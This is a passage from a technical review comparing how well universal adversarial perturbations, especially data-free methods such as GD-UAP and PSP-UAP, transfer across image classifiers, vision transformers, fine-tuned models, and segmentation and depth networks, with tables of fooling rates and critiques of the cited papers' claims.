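| VGG-16 | 56.57 | 63.15 | 70.50 | 62.00 | 59.48 |
| VGG-19 | 63.68 | 57.38 | 67.36 | 63.54 | 58.91 |
| ResNet-152 | 55.37 | 65.40 | 77.69 | 69.11 | 67.33 |
| GoogLeNet | 59.58 | 69.65 | 70.14 | 71.85 | 66.28 |
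| Black-box average | 59.30 | 59.97 | 70.43 | 63.94 | 60.44 |
| White-box average | 87.95 | 86.39 | 89.95 | 95.93 | 94.88 |

PSP-UAP transfers better than SGA-UAP from four of the five surrogates. From GoogLeNet, SGA-UAP transfers better by 1.7 points, less than the 3.5-point gap between the published averages (75.90% against 72.39%). SGA-UAP is ahead in six of the 20 surrogate-target pairs. The largest gap is 25 points in PSP-UAP's favor, from VGG-16 to ResNet-152.

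Among the data-free methods, PSP-UAP leads the other two by about ten points on transfer and by two to four points white-box. Lee and colleagues cite its 70.1% against TRM-UAP's 69.6% on GoogLeNet alone as evidence of better transferability. That gap is too small to support the claim, because individual rates from this surrogate had standard deviations of up to two points across runs.

AT-UAP best shows how much ILSVRC images help, because it has versions with and without them. The images raise its average fooling rate by seven points in the white-box setting and one point in the black-box setting. Most of what the method learns from them seems to concern the surrogate's own decision boundaries, which other networks don't share.

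Training images helped GD-UAP more, at least in one direction. Mopuri and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-18 that fooled VGG-13 at a rate of 37.82% with no prior, 44.70% with the range prior and 60.86% with training images. From VGG-13 to ResNet-18, the rates were 35.08%, 39.14% and 43.92%. Without images, over-firing finds weak perturbations on residual networks, so the perturbations computed on ResNet-18 had more room to improve.

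Newer methods that use images still trail the data-free PSP-UAP when the surrogate is AlexNet, the only one that allows a comparison. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, the new method's average fooling rate on the four other networks is 56.02% with the larger training set and 50.92% with 500 images. PSP-UAP reaches 66.46%. These figures come from different papers, but SGA-UAP scores 51.58% in one and 53.21% in the other, so the set-ups can't be very different. The original method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averages 32.41% in the same test. GD-UAP had already beaten that in 2018, averaging 47.09% from CaffeNet to the same four networks.

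### What makes a perturbation portable?

Liu and colleagues attribute transfer to the shallow layers, whose generic features they expect most networks to share. However, they report their experiment on the proportion of layers only for white-box attacks, so it provides little evidence about other targets.

On ResNet-152, PSP-UAP keeps more than twice as many layers as TRM-UAP and transfers 12 points better, so a perturbation can transfer without being confined to the shallowest layers. This is evidence against a strong version of the shallow-layer account, but it doesn't refute the account, because PSP-UAP also changes the inputs.

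Liu and colleagues also measure transfer by how decisively the target errs. For a photograph $x$ with true label $t$, they take

$$\max_{j \neq t} F_j(x+\delta) - F_t(x+\delta)$$

where $F_j$ is the target's score for label $j$ before the softmax. The result is positive when a wrong label beats the right one, and it grows with the margin. They average it over photographs that the target classifies correctly without the perturbation. TRM-UAP scores higher than GD-UAP and Cosine-UAP in most pairings, with the widest gaps on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. An average margin can rise because the same photographs are misclassified more confidently, so a higher value doesn't always mean a higher fooling rate. It is still one of the few comparisons in which one team measured the transfer of all three methods.

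### Newer convolutional networks

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on four networks that came after VGG. The last column gives the average when they added the same perturbations to the five older networks' inputs.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v3-Large | Inception-v3 | Average of the other three | Average on the older five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **77.60** | 66.11 | 70.50 | 42.32 | 59.64 | 67.81 |
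| DenseNet-121 | 53.03 | **85.81** | 50.22 | 50.73 | 51.33 | 62.65 |
| MobileNet-v3-Large | 54.38 | 54.62 | **90.39** | 46.29 | 51.76 | 67.86 |
| Inception-v3 | 57.60 | 57.50 | 70.20 | **65.38** | 61.77 | 65.36 |

PSP-UAP's black-box fooling rates here range from 42% to 71% and average 56.1%, nearly 24 points below its white-box average of 79.8%. TRM-UAP's average falls from 70.2% white-box to 45.0% black-box on the same networks. Lee and colleagues give no noise rates for these targets, so the rates of 8% to 13% for the older targets have to serve as a guide.

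The same perturbations average a 65.9% fooling rate on the five older networks, so those networks are easier targets, and transfer results measured only on them overestimate fooling on later designs. Lee and colleagues report the reverse direction, from older surrogates to newer targets, for only two networks, both adversarially trained.

All of these rates depend heavily on the budget. For the four newer networks, Lee and colleagues also tried limits of 8 and 16:

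| Budget | PSP-UAP, white-box average | PSP-UAP, black-box average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.6% | 43.4% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 56.1% |
| 16 | 96.1% | 81.7% |

A perturbation computed on a different network fools more images at a budget of 16 than one computed on the target network does at 10. Comparing universal perturbations with attacks on single images can therefore be misleading, because single-image attacks often use the larger budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, follows common practice in setting the budget at 16.

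### ConvNeXt and vision transformers

The only evidence on how well data-free perturbations fool vision transformers covers one model, DeiT III, in one appendix table. Lee and colleagues computed PSP-UAP and TRM-UAP perturbations on DeiT III and on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, then tested them on both models and the five older networks.

| Surrogate and method | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT III | Average on the older five |
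|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, PSP-UAP | **86.57** | 13.94 | 59.49 |
| ConvNeXt-B, TRM-UAP | **40.71** | 10.10 | 34.67 |
| DeiT III, PSP-UAP | 19.98 | **9.54** | 43.05 |
| DeiT III, TRM-UAP | 14.18 | **6.73** | 36.01 |

The highest fooling rate of any perturbation transferred to DeiT III is 13.94%, close to the rate for random noise on the older classifiers. ConvNeXt-B behaves like other convolutional networks when it is the surrogate. It has been tested as a target only with the two perturbations from DeiT III, and neither changed more than a fifth of its labels. It is unknown whether a perturbation from VGG-16 or ResNet-50 would fool either model.

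The strangest result is that a perturbation computed on DeiT III has almost no effect on DeiT III itself but changes the labels of 43.05% of photographs on the older convolutional networks. This is more likely because the older networks are sensitive to many kinds of regular patterns, as their drop in accuracy under a plain checkerboard suggests, than because the method found something general in the transformer. Lee and colleagues list the share of layers they used for nine networks but not for DeiT III, so it isn't clear which of its activations the loss was raising.

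They write that weak transfer to transformers seems inherent to universal perturbations, with or without data. Attacks that use training images also transfer poorly, but they work well in the white-box setting. In *FG-UAP* (2022), perturbations computed on three sizes of DeiT, an earlier version of the same transformer, changed between 83.47% and 92.54% of labels on their own surrogate, but only between 20.48% and 36.79% on another DeiT. So a single pattern can fool a transformer most of the time, but data-free methods haven't found one, and those found with training images mostly work only on the transformer they were computed on.

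Those perturbations also fooled convolutional networks more often than they fooled other transformers. Their fooling rate averaged 43.8% over the five older networks that Lee and colleagues use, almost the same as PSP-UAP's 43.05% with DeiT III as the surrogate. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits the view that these five networks are easy to fool, since the two sets of perturbations differ greatly in how well they fool their own surrogates.

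Two other studies with data-dependent perturbations find the same asymmetry. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports white-box success rates of around 90% on both transformers and convolutional networks, but finds transformers clearly more robust to perturbations made on other models. MLP-Mixer, which replaces both convolution and attention with fully connected layers, was more vulnerable than either, so a newer architecture is not necessarily more robust.

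In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), the perturbations had to keep working after random rotations, shifts and similar changes. Perturbations made on one of four convolutional models, three of which were versions of Inception-v3, succeeded at least 65% of the time on each of the others. The success rate dropped to between 32% and 43% when perturbations were transferred to or from ViT, a transformer. The perturbation made on ViT succeeded 88.5% of the time on ViT itself.

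Results on one transformer don't generalize to all of them, either. *NAT* (2025) trains generators, networks that produce a new perturbation for each image, and tests them on 41 architectures. This is easier than fooling every image with one pattern, so its rates are useful only for comparing targets. Across one group of 20 generators, the fooling rate was between 16% and 35% on the transformer MViT and between 67% and 91% on MobileViT. MobileViT's mix of convolution and attention doesn't seem enough to explain its weakness, since Conformer also mixes them and its rates were between 25% and 46%.

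The 2026 benchmark of attacks on single images includes four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) among its eight standard undefended targets. Lee and colleagues name perturbations designed for transformers as future work. The 13.94% on DeiT III is the only transformer result for PSP-UAP, and until someone runs a data-free method against a set of transformers like the benchmark's, we can't tell whether that figure is typical or unusually low.

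## How far does fooling fall on a model trained on different data?

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture often doesn't know its training data either, so the surrogate may have been trained on different images than the target.

### From ILSVRC networks to Places-205 networks

Mopuri and Garg based their "triply universal" claim on a test in which they took Fast Feature Fool perturbations made for three ILSVRC networks and applied them to the same architectures trained on Places-205. They measured fooling on the Places-205 networks with 20,500 validation images, and repeated the test with perturbations from the original method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

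Mopuri and Garg published only the absolute change in the fooling rate between the two datasets, so the figures don't show whether a rate rose or fell. The table also gives a rate on the Places-205 network, calculated by assuming that the rate fell. For the original method, the ILSVRC rates are the ones its inventors published, which Mopuri and Garg may not have matched exactly. Rates are in per cent and changes are in percentage points.

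| Network | Data-free, ILSVRC rate | Change | Places-205 rate if it fell | Original method, ILSVRC rate | Change | Places-205 rate if it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 80.92 | 18.59 | 62.33 | 93.3 | 30.05 | 63.25 |
| VGG-16 | 47.10 | 3.96 | 43.14 | 78.3 | 18.89 | 59.41 |
| GoogLeNet | 56.44 | 6.10 | 50.34 | 78.9 | 24.50 | 54.40 |

The original method's fooling rate must have fallen on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, since a rise of the same size would take it above 100%. Mopuri and Garg describe the data-free change on CaffeNet as a drop. On VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the data-free rate may have risen, to 51.06% and 62.54% respectively, or fallen.

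The fooling rates of the data-free perturbations changed less than those of the original method on all three networks, by 9.6 points on average against 24.5. Mopuri and Garg conclude that the data-free perturbations transfer far better, but a smaller change doesn't mean that more photographs are fooled. The signs of the changes are missing. If all the rates fell, the original method still fooled more images on every Places-205 network, because it started from a much higher rate. On VGG-16 it was ahead even if the data-free rate rose. The missing sign affects which method was ahead only on GoogLeNet.

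CaffeNet's drop is large partly because Mopuri and Garg tested that perturbation on an AlexNet trained on Places-205, and the two designs differ slightly. Even so, changing the dataset seems to reduce fooling less than changing the architecture. When they moved the same three perturbations to the other ILSVRC architectures, the fooling rate fell by an average of 38.3 points for the CaffeNet perturbation, 5.6 for VGG-16 and 12.0 for GoogLeNet, compared with 18.6, 4.0 and 6.1 when they changed the dataset.

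### A comparison in which nothing transfers

Mopuri and colleagues published a better-known comparison in the GD-UAP paper. The arrows in its headings refer only to the photographs that the original method used.

| Network | Places-205 → ILSVRC, GD-UAP | Places-205 → ILSVRC, original method | ILSVRC → Places-205, GD-UAP | ILSVRC → Places-205, original method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 87.02 | 73.09 | 88.61 | 77.21 |
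| GoogLeNet | 71.44 | 28.17 | 83.37 | 52.53 |

On the ILSVRC GoogLeNet, GD-UAP is 43 points ahead. But all of these rates are white-box, so the table can't show how well GD-UAP works on a model trained on different data.

Mopuri and colleagues cite it as evidence that the original method is weak in black-box attacks, although the attacker here had the target's architecture and parameters.

In the table, networks trained on Places-205 are easier to fool. GD-UAP's rate on GoogLeNet is 12 points higher on the Places-205 version, and the original method's is 24 points higher. When Mopuri and Garg ran Fast Feature Fool from scratch on the Places-205 networks, its rate rose by 22 points on GoogLeNet (78.08% against 56.44%) and 7 points on CaffeNet (87.61% against 80.92%). This may be because scene categories overlap more than object categories. If a photograph could pass for a bedroom or a hotel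 room, a small perturbation is enough to change its label.

The early transfer test moved perturbations from ILSVRC to Places-205, where the target network is easier to fool, so the transfer looks more successful than it would on a harder target. The 6.10-point change on GoogLeNet compares the transferred perturbation's fooling rate with its own rate on ILSVRC. A more useful comparison is with a perturbation computed on the Places-205 network itself, which fools that network 78.08% of the time. The transferred perturbation reached either 50.34% or 62.54%, so not having the target's weights lowered the fooling rate by about 28 or 16 points. If the perturbation had moved from Places-205 to ILSVRC, the target would have been harder to fool, and the drop would probably have looked larger.

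### Do the wrong photographs have to hurt?

The original method did very badly on the ILSVRC GoogLeNet with Places-205 photographs. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) suggests that the loss was at fault, not the photographs. The researchers found that a network's scores for a perturbed photograph resemble its scores for the perturbation alone, the dominance that Zhang and colleagues described a year later. When the perturbation was aimed at one chosen label, the scores for the perturbed photograph had almost no correlation with those for the original photograph. The researchers concluded that the photograph acts as background noise, so photographs from any dataset might work.

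To test this, they computed targeted perturbations, which try to give every image the same label $t$, by minimising

$$L = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} s_i(x+\delta) - s_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the network's score for label $i$, and $x$ is a proxy image, a photograph from a dataset other than the target's. The loss falls as the score of label $t$ increases relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once $t$ leads by $\kappa$. The other labels' scores serve only as a reference, so the optimiser raises the score of $t$ without trying to lower the others. Each run took 1,000 steps at a budget of 10, and the researchers averaged the results over eight target labels.

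On GoogLeNet, the fooling rate was 77.7% with ImageNet training photographs, 76.8% with COCO, 76.7% with Pascal VOC and 76.4% with Places365. The standard deviations were three to four points, so these figures are effectively equal. Results on ResNet-152 were also close, at 79.9% with COCO, 79.1% with Pascal VOC and 78.0% with Places365.

The original method's 28.17% with scene photographs comes from a different copy of the network and a slightly different measure, because the 2020 paper describes its rate as the share of images misclassified, which would include images the network already got wrong. These differences can't account for a gap of 48 points. More likely, the gap arises because the original method depends on where each photograph lies, whereas this loss pushes every image toward the same label.

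Photographs from the model's own training dataset still help. The untargeted loss needs the true label of each photograph, so the researchers could run it only on ImageNet, where its fooling rate averaged 92.9% over five networks. The targeted loss with COCO photographs averaged 86.1%. Plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well as backgrounds than photographs, consistent with the later Cosine-UAP results.

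COCO, Pascal VOC and Places365 all contain ordinary photographs. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) used more unusual images. They trained a generator that, like those in *NAT*, makes new noise for each image, and they clipped its output to the perturbation budget. The generator's loss compares a fixed classifier's scores for the image before and after the noise is added.

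With a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet as the fixed classifier, the generator fooled that network on 99.58% of ImageNet photographs after training on paintings, 99.83% after training on comics and 99.75% after training on ImageNet itself. The paper's abstract reports success rates of about 99% for attacks learned on "Paintings, Cartoons or Medical images". Those generators were trained against ImageNet networks, and only the training images came from another domain, much as in the GD-UAP comparison.

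*Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) instead varies the images that receive the noise. Its attack, ICE, computes noise for one image at a time. The noise had a similar texture whatever dataset the image came from, so the researchers added the noise made for each of 1,000 images to the other 999, and then to images from datasets with other resolutions. They report that the noise was universal in both tests. ICE computes its noise from real images, so this doesn't directly support data-free methods, but it suggests that a pattern can work on more than one kind of image.

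### Targets that started from an ImageNet network

Many classifiers start as a public ImageNet network, which a company then fine-tunes, or trains further, on its own photographs. Those photographs may be very different from ImageNet, but the classifier still inherits the public network's weights, which an attacker can also download.

Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, fine-tuned ImageNet networks on three datasets. Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects in 101 categories. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten categories, which they enlarged to 224 by 224. The third is a cosmetics insurer's private collection of pictures of products, allergic skin and medical records. They attacked the fine-tuned networks with GD-UAP and the original method, apparently using the perturbations released for the ImageNet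 networks. They also tested their own attack, which computes new noise for each photograph from the public network.

The table averages their results over GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. All figures are in per cent.

| Target's dataset | Error on clean images | Original method | GD-UAP | New noise for each photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 14.76 | 21.18 | 23.24 | 28.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.37 | 14.15 | 18.04 | 26.12 |
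| Cosmetic insurance | 12.20 | 15.43 | 18.45 | 22.72 |

On the ILSVRC versions of these three networks, GD-UAP with the range prior has an average fooling rate of 57.3%, and the original method has 80.4%. Both lose most of their effect on the versions trained on other data, but the original method loses more and fools fewer images than GD-UAP in all nine combinations of network and dataset. This is clearer support than the Places-205 test for the claim that data-free perturbations depend less on the training data. The advantage is weak, though, because GD-UAP itself fools fewer than a quarter of the images.

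Even these rates may overstate the effect, because Huan and colleagues give no rate for random noise as a baseline. On ImageNet networks, Naseer and colleagues found that Gaussian noise within a budget of 10 changed between 17.1% and 23.6% of labels, about what GD-UAP achieves on the fine-tuned networks. The uniform noise in the GD-UAP experiments changed only 8% to 13%, so the type of noise matters, and these figures don't show how fine-tuned networks would respond to either.

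The rates on CIFAR-10 also look like a minimum that depends little on which perturbation is used. The GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 perturbations fooled their own ILSVRC networks at very different rates (71.44%, 63.08% and 37.3%), but fooled the CIFAR-10 versions at similar rates (18.81%, 17.23% and 18.09%). If much of each pattern's specific effect had carried over, the order would probably have stayed the same.

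It is also unclear whether the figures from Huan and colleagues are fooling rates or error rates. They define the fooling rate as the share of changed labels, but their table lists it next to the error rate on clean images, and the two are suspiciously close. FGSM, a simple attack that takes one step along the gradient, scores between 0.4 and 2.5 points above the clean error in all twelve cases, and the share of changed labels has no reason to follow the clean error so closely. If these are error rates, GD-UAP added 8.7 points of error on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on Caltech-101 and 6.3 on the insurance pictures. A few entries elsewhere in the results are lower than the clean error, so the question remains open, but GD-UAP isn't a serious threat to these targets under either reading.

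Fooling falls further when the architecture also differs. The per-photograph attack averaged 25.91% when the public network and the target shared an architecture and 15.04% when they didn't. The average clean error was 11.6%.

Fine-tuned networks are not safe in general. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) also computed new noise for each photograph. They reported an average success rate above 90% at a budget of 10 against vision transformers fine-tuned on ten datasets. Like the activation methods, their attack used the public network's internal features, but it pushed them away from the features of the clean photograph. Their result suggests that the low rates in the earlier test were due more to the attacks than to the targets, although the architectures differ as well.

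*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) finds that fine-tuned networks inherit a weakness to universal perturbations from the pre-trained network. The study computed a universal perturbation on a pre-trained network and tested it on networks fine-tuned from it for other tasks, and on networks trained on those tasks from scratch. The perturbation fooled the fine-tuned networks, which the study takes as evidence that fine-tuning preserves the features that make a network easy to attack. A universal perturbation computed on a fine-tuned network was also much stronger than one computed on a network trained from scratch.

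*Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) describes the attack most similar to GD-UAP in this setting. The attack raises activations only in the low-level layers of a pre-trained network, and adds random noise to the inputs during the optimisation. Ban and Dong tested the resulting universal perturbations on ten downstream tasks without using knowledge of those tasks, and report a large improvement over earlier methods. According to Zheng and colleagues, the perturbations are computed on the pre-training dataset, so the attack isn't data-free in the way GD-UAP is. But the attacker doesn't need images from the target's fine-tuning data, which a company is likely to keep private.

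The best layers to attack for reaching other data depend partly on how the surrogate was trained, though concentrating on early layers makes sense if fine-tuning changes them least. Zheng and colleagues attacked each layer of three transformers with the same design, pre-trained on ImageNet in different ways, and looked for the layer whose features they could disturb most. It was among the first three layers for the network pre-trained with MAE, in the middle for DINO and at the end for AugReg. Attacks that disturbed features more also succeeded more on the CIFAR-10 versions of the networks. Targets adapted by changing only a few added parameters were more vulnerable than fully fine-tuned ones, as one would expect if keeping more of the public weights preserves more of their weaknesses.

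### A surrogate that learned from X-rays

Naseer and colleagues tested the largest gap between domains. They trained generators against ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and used them on classifiers trained on ImageNet. The first four rows of the table are from that test. In the last row, the fixed classifier is a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. All figures are fooling rates in per cent at a budget of 10.

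| Surrogate and training pictures | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian noise) | 23.59 | 18.06 | 17.05 |
| ChexNet, X-rays | 40.81 | 22.00 | 20.53 |
| ChexNet, paintings | 47.12 | 31.52 | 29.00 |
| ChexNet, comics | 48.47 | 33.69 | 31.81 |
| ImageNet ResNet-152, paintings | 85.88 | no figure | 75.21 |

Naseer and colleagues describe transfer from ChexNet as much better than Gaussian noise. That is fair for VGG-19, but on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, training on X-rays improves on noise by only about four points. The success rates of about 88% and 72% in their conclusion are for a perturbation budget of 32, at which Gaussian noise alone changes 61% of labels on VGG-19 and 47% on ResNet-50.

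The two rows for paintings are the most informative, because only the surrogate differs between them. ChexNet has the same architecture as the DenseNet-121 target, but its generator fools that target on 29.00% of images, while the ResNet-152 generator fools it on 75.21%. ResNet-152 may be the better surrogate for other reasons, but the gap of 46 points suggests that a surrogate's training data can matter more than its architecture. In the Places-205 test, changing the dataset had seemed to reduce fooling less than changing the architecture. ILSVRC and Places-205 both consist of colour photographs of the everyday world, so networks trained on them probably have many early filters in common, while a network trained on X-rays can work without many of those filters.

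This test has no result for GD-UAP. The generator adapts its noise to each photograph and learns from tens of thousands of pictures, so a fixed pattern computed by over-firing ChexNet would probably have done worse. The attack also goes in the less useful direction, since ImageNet networks are public and an attacker would normally want to use one to attack a private medical model.

### Why the rates don't yet form a curve

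Data-free perturbations from ILSVRC networks fool between 43% and 63% of images on Places-205 networks, about 23% on Caltech-101 and about 18% on CIFAR-10 and the insurance pictures. This drop can't be put down to the difference in training data alone, because the Places-205 figures are for Fast Feature Fool and the rest are for GD-UAP. The number of labels also falls, from 205 to 101 to ten. A network with only ten labels may change its answer less often whatever its training pictures looked like, and enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures lack the fine detail of a photograph.

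The order of the fooling rates is also hard to reconcile with the inherited weights. Fine-tuned networks start from the surrogate's weights, so they should be easier to fool than networks trained from scratch on other data. Caltech-101 consists of ordinary photographs of objects, as ILSVRC mostly does, yet the fooling rate on Caltech-101 is much lower than on Places-205, which has different subject matter.

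A cleaner test would compare the fooling rates of random noise, the transferred perturbation and a perturbation computed on the target model itself. Mopuri and Garg omit the noise comparison on Places-205, and Huan and colleagues omit both the noise and a GD-UAP perturbation computed on the fine-tuned network. Without these comparisons, a low fooling rate could mean either that the perturbation transfers badly or that the target model is hard to fool with any perturbation.

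In their supplement, Naseer and colleagues describe a suitable design that they used to test their own attack. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two halves, trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on each half, and measured how well attacks carried over to unseen classes. The halves have the same number of classes and the same source of photographs, so only the objects differ. Lee and colleagues' 2025 comparison uses only ILSVRC networks, so running PSP-UAP or TRM-UAP on networks trained this way would also show whether the recent gains carry over to other data.

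## Does the method work on segmentation and depth estimation?

Every target so far has been a classifier, which gives one label per photograph. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and a depth network estimates a distance for every pixel. The same GD-UAP loss applies to all three because it only measures how strongly the convolutional layers respond. Mopuri and colleagues crafted a separate perturbation on each segmentation and depth network they tested, so all the GD-UAP results in this section are white-box.

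### A fooling rate for any metric

For these tasks, the researchers needed a new definition of fooling. They introduced the generalized fooling rate, or GFR, which starts from any metric $M$ that scores a network's output between 0 and a best possible value $R$:

$$\text{GFR}(M) = \frac{R - M(\hat{y}_\delta,\, \hat{y})}{R}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the network's output for the clean image and $\hat{y}_\delta$ is its output for the perturbed one. $M$ normally compares an output with the correct answer, but the GFR uses the clean output in place of the correct answer. If $M$ is classification accuracy, the GFR is the ordinary fooling rate. For example, a perturbation that leaves 41.38% of predicted labels unchanged has a GFR of 58.62%.

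For segmentation, the usual metric is mean intersection over union (mean IoU). The IoU for one category is the number of pixels that both outputs assign to it, divided by the number that at least one output assigns to it. The mean IoU is the average over the categories.

Suppose a network labels six pixels of a ten-pixel strip as background and four as cat, and the perturbation changes two of the cat labels to background. The IoU is 6/8 for background and 2/4 for cat, so the mean is 0.625 and the GFR is 37.5%. If $M$ were the share of pixels that keep their label, the GFR would be 20%. Because the rate depends on the metric, a GFR means little unless the metric is named.

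Comparing the perturbed output with the clean output separates the effect of the perturbation from the network's own mistakes. A bad network might label all ten pixels as background whatever its input. Its mean IoU against the correct labels would be 0.3, which would look like 70% fooling even without an attack. Its GFR would be zero, because the perturbation doesn't change its output. Mopuri and colleagues want such a network to count as robust, even though it is useless.

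An attacker can also compute the GFR on unlabelled photographs, because it doesn't require correct answers. That suits GD-UAP, whose stopping rule is based on how many outputs change on unrelated pictures that have no segmentation maps or measured depths. The drawback is that changes that correct mistakes also raise the GFR.

### Segmentation on Pascal VOC

Metzen and colleagues had already made universal perturbations for segmentation in 2017, using training images and a loss designed to change the label of each pixel. Some of these perturbations made a network output a segmentation map chosen in advance. GD-UAP needs neither training images nor a pixel-label loss.

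Mopuri and colleagues tested the method on 736 Pascal VOC images and four networks, each built on a classifier. FCN-Alex and FCN-8s-VGG are fully convolutional networks based on AlexNet and VGG-16. DL-VGG and DL-RN101 use a later design, DeepLab, with VGG-16 and ResNet-101 as their bases. In the table, the GFR is for perturbations computed with no prior, and the last three columns give the mean IoU against the correct labels. All figures are percentages.

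| Network | GFR, no prior | Mean IoU, clean images | Mean IoU, random noise | Mean IoU, GD-UAP with range prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | 80.15 | 46.21 | 45.72 | 10.37 |
| FCN-8s-VGG | 49.42 | 65.49 | 64.34 | 39.08 |
| DL-VGG | 55.90 | 62.10 | 61.13 | 35.41 |
| DL-RN101 | 37.06 | 74.94 | 73.42 | 58.66 |

The method works on segmentation networks, but its effect depends heavily on the network. With the range prior, FCN-Alex loses 78% of its clean score, the two networks based on VGG-16 lose 40% and 43%, and DL-RN101 loses 22%. DL-RN101 under attack still scores higher than FCN-Alex does on clean images.

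The order is the same as for classifiers, where GD-UAP without a prior fooled CaffeNet far more often than VGG-16, and VGG-16 more often than ResNet-152. The classifier inside a segmentation network therefore seems to matter more than the task, although four networks are a small sample and the segmentation and classification rates use different metrics.

Random noise gives a GFR of 9% to 14% on these networks but lowers the mean IoU by at most 1.5 points. The two measures differ because much of what noise changes was already wrong or uncertain, probably along the outlines of objects. Changing a pixel from one wrong label to another makes the prediction no less accurate but still counts in the GFR. Noise alone would have produced perhaps a quarter of the 37.06% GFR on DL-RN101.

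### The background problem

Most of the pixels in Pascal VOC are background, which affects both the attack and how its success is measured. Suppose 70% of the pixels in a test set are background and a perturbation makes the network label everything as background. Only 30% of the pixel labels change, but the network misses every object. Mean IoU reflects this because it weights all 21 categories equally. The IoU falls to 0.7 for background and to zero for each of the 20 object categories, so the mean is about 0.03.

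The imbalance between background and objects affects the attack when it uses real images, because GD-UAP's loss adds up activations over the whole image. If an image is mostly background, the perturbation is optimized mainly to strengthen responses to background. Mopuri and colleagues therefore also computed perturbations on training images with less background. These lowered the mean IoU to 8.03% on FCN-Alex and 28.05% on FCN-8s-VGG, which is 2 and 11 points lower than with the range prior.

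They write that fooling rates rise monotonically as the method receives more information about the data, but their segmentation rates include exceptions, and their depth results include larger ones.

An attack that computes new noise for each image can do far more damage than even the stronger of these perturbations. One such attack, by Xie and colleagues, lowered the mean IoU to 3.98% on FCN-Alex and 4.02% on FCN-8s-VGG. The comparison is uneven on the two DeepLab networks, because GD-UAP computed its perturbation on the target network, while the noise from Xie and colleagues' attack came from a different one. GD-UAP lowered the mean IoU to 35.41% on DL-VGG and 58.66% on DL-RN101, against 43.96% and 73.01% for the other attack. Mopuri and colleagues note the difference and offer the figures only as a reference point, so the results don't show that GD-UAP is the stronger attack. They do show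 that noise computed for single images can transfer badly, since 73.01% is almost what random noise leaves.

The networks also still segment some objects correctly. In one example that the researchers present as a failure, FCN-8s-VGG still outlines the people in a photograph correctly under every version of the perturbation. In another example, four networks that produced similar maps for a clean photograph produced very different ones after each received its own perturbation. Over-firing disturbs the output without controlling how it changes, so an attacker can't rely on it to make a particular object disappear.

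### Depth from a single photograph

Monodepth is an encoder-decoder network that estimates depth from one photograph by compressing it into features and then expanding them into a depth map. It learns from pairs of pictures taken by two cameras side by side, so it needs no measured depths for training. Mopuri and colleagues attacked two versions trained on KITTI, one based on ResNet-50 and one on VGG. They used a standard split of the dataset, with 23,488 images for training and validation and 697 for testing. The version of the attack with real images used 10,000 pictures from the KITTI training set.

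Researchers score depth maps with several metrics at once. If $d$ is the true depth of a pixel, $\hat{d}$ is the estimate and $N$ is the number of pixels, then

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{|\hat{d}-d|}{d} \qquad \text{SqRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{(\hat{d}-d)^2}{d}$$

Both are errors, so a successful attack raises them. The threshold metric is the share of pixels for which

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat{d}}{d},\, \frac{d}{\hat{d}}\right) < 1.25$$

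and a successful attack lowers it. The paper describes this as a limit on the difference between estimate and truth, "1.25 units", but the standard metric limits their ratio. An estimate of 12 metres for an object 10 metres away passes, and so does an estimate of 60 metres for one 50 metres away.

| Condition | ResNet-50, AbsRel | ResNet-50, SqRel | ResNet-50, share within 1.25 | VGG, AbsRel | VGG, SqRel | VGG, share within 1.25 |
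|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.133 | 1.148 | 0.829 | 0.148 | 1.344 | 0.803 |
| Random noise | 0.134 | 1.159 | 0.827 | 0.149 | 1.353 | 0.800 |
| GD-UAP, no prior | 0.201 | 1.810 | 0.688 | 0.192 | 1.802 | 0.704 |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 0.319 | 3.292 | 0.460 | 0.212 | 2.073 | 0.658 |
| GD-UAP, training images | 0.380 | 10.278 | 0.708 | 0.355 | 9.612 | 0.714 |
| Average training depth for every pixel | 0.361 | 4.826 | 0.638 | 0.361 | 4.826 | 0.638 |

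For comparison, the last row gives the scores of a method that ignores the picture and always answers with the average depth of the training set. A network that scores worse than this has become less useful than a fixed guess.

Random noise barely affects depth networks, but perturbations that make their neurons over-fire do. Without a prior, these perturbations lower the share of pixels within the threshold by 14 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 10 on VGG. With the range prior, the drops are 37 and 14.5 points. The ResNet-50 network is the more vulnerable of the two, unlike ResNet-152 among the classifiers and DL-RN101 among the segmentation networks.

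Perturbations made without a prior, and so without any information about the data, make the depth maps worse, but both networks still beat the fixed guess on all six reported metrics. Under the range prior, the VGG version still beats it on all six, while the ResNet-50 version falls below it on four. Mopuri and colleagues conclude that regression networks, which output quantities instead of labels, are "equally susceptible" to universal attacks, which looks too strong given these results.

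### Why the metrics disagree about the strongest attack

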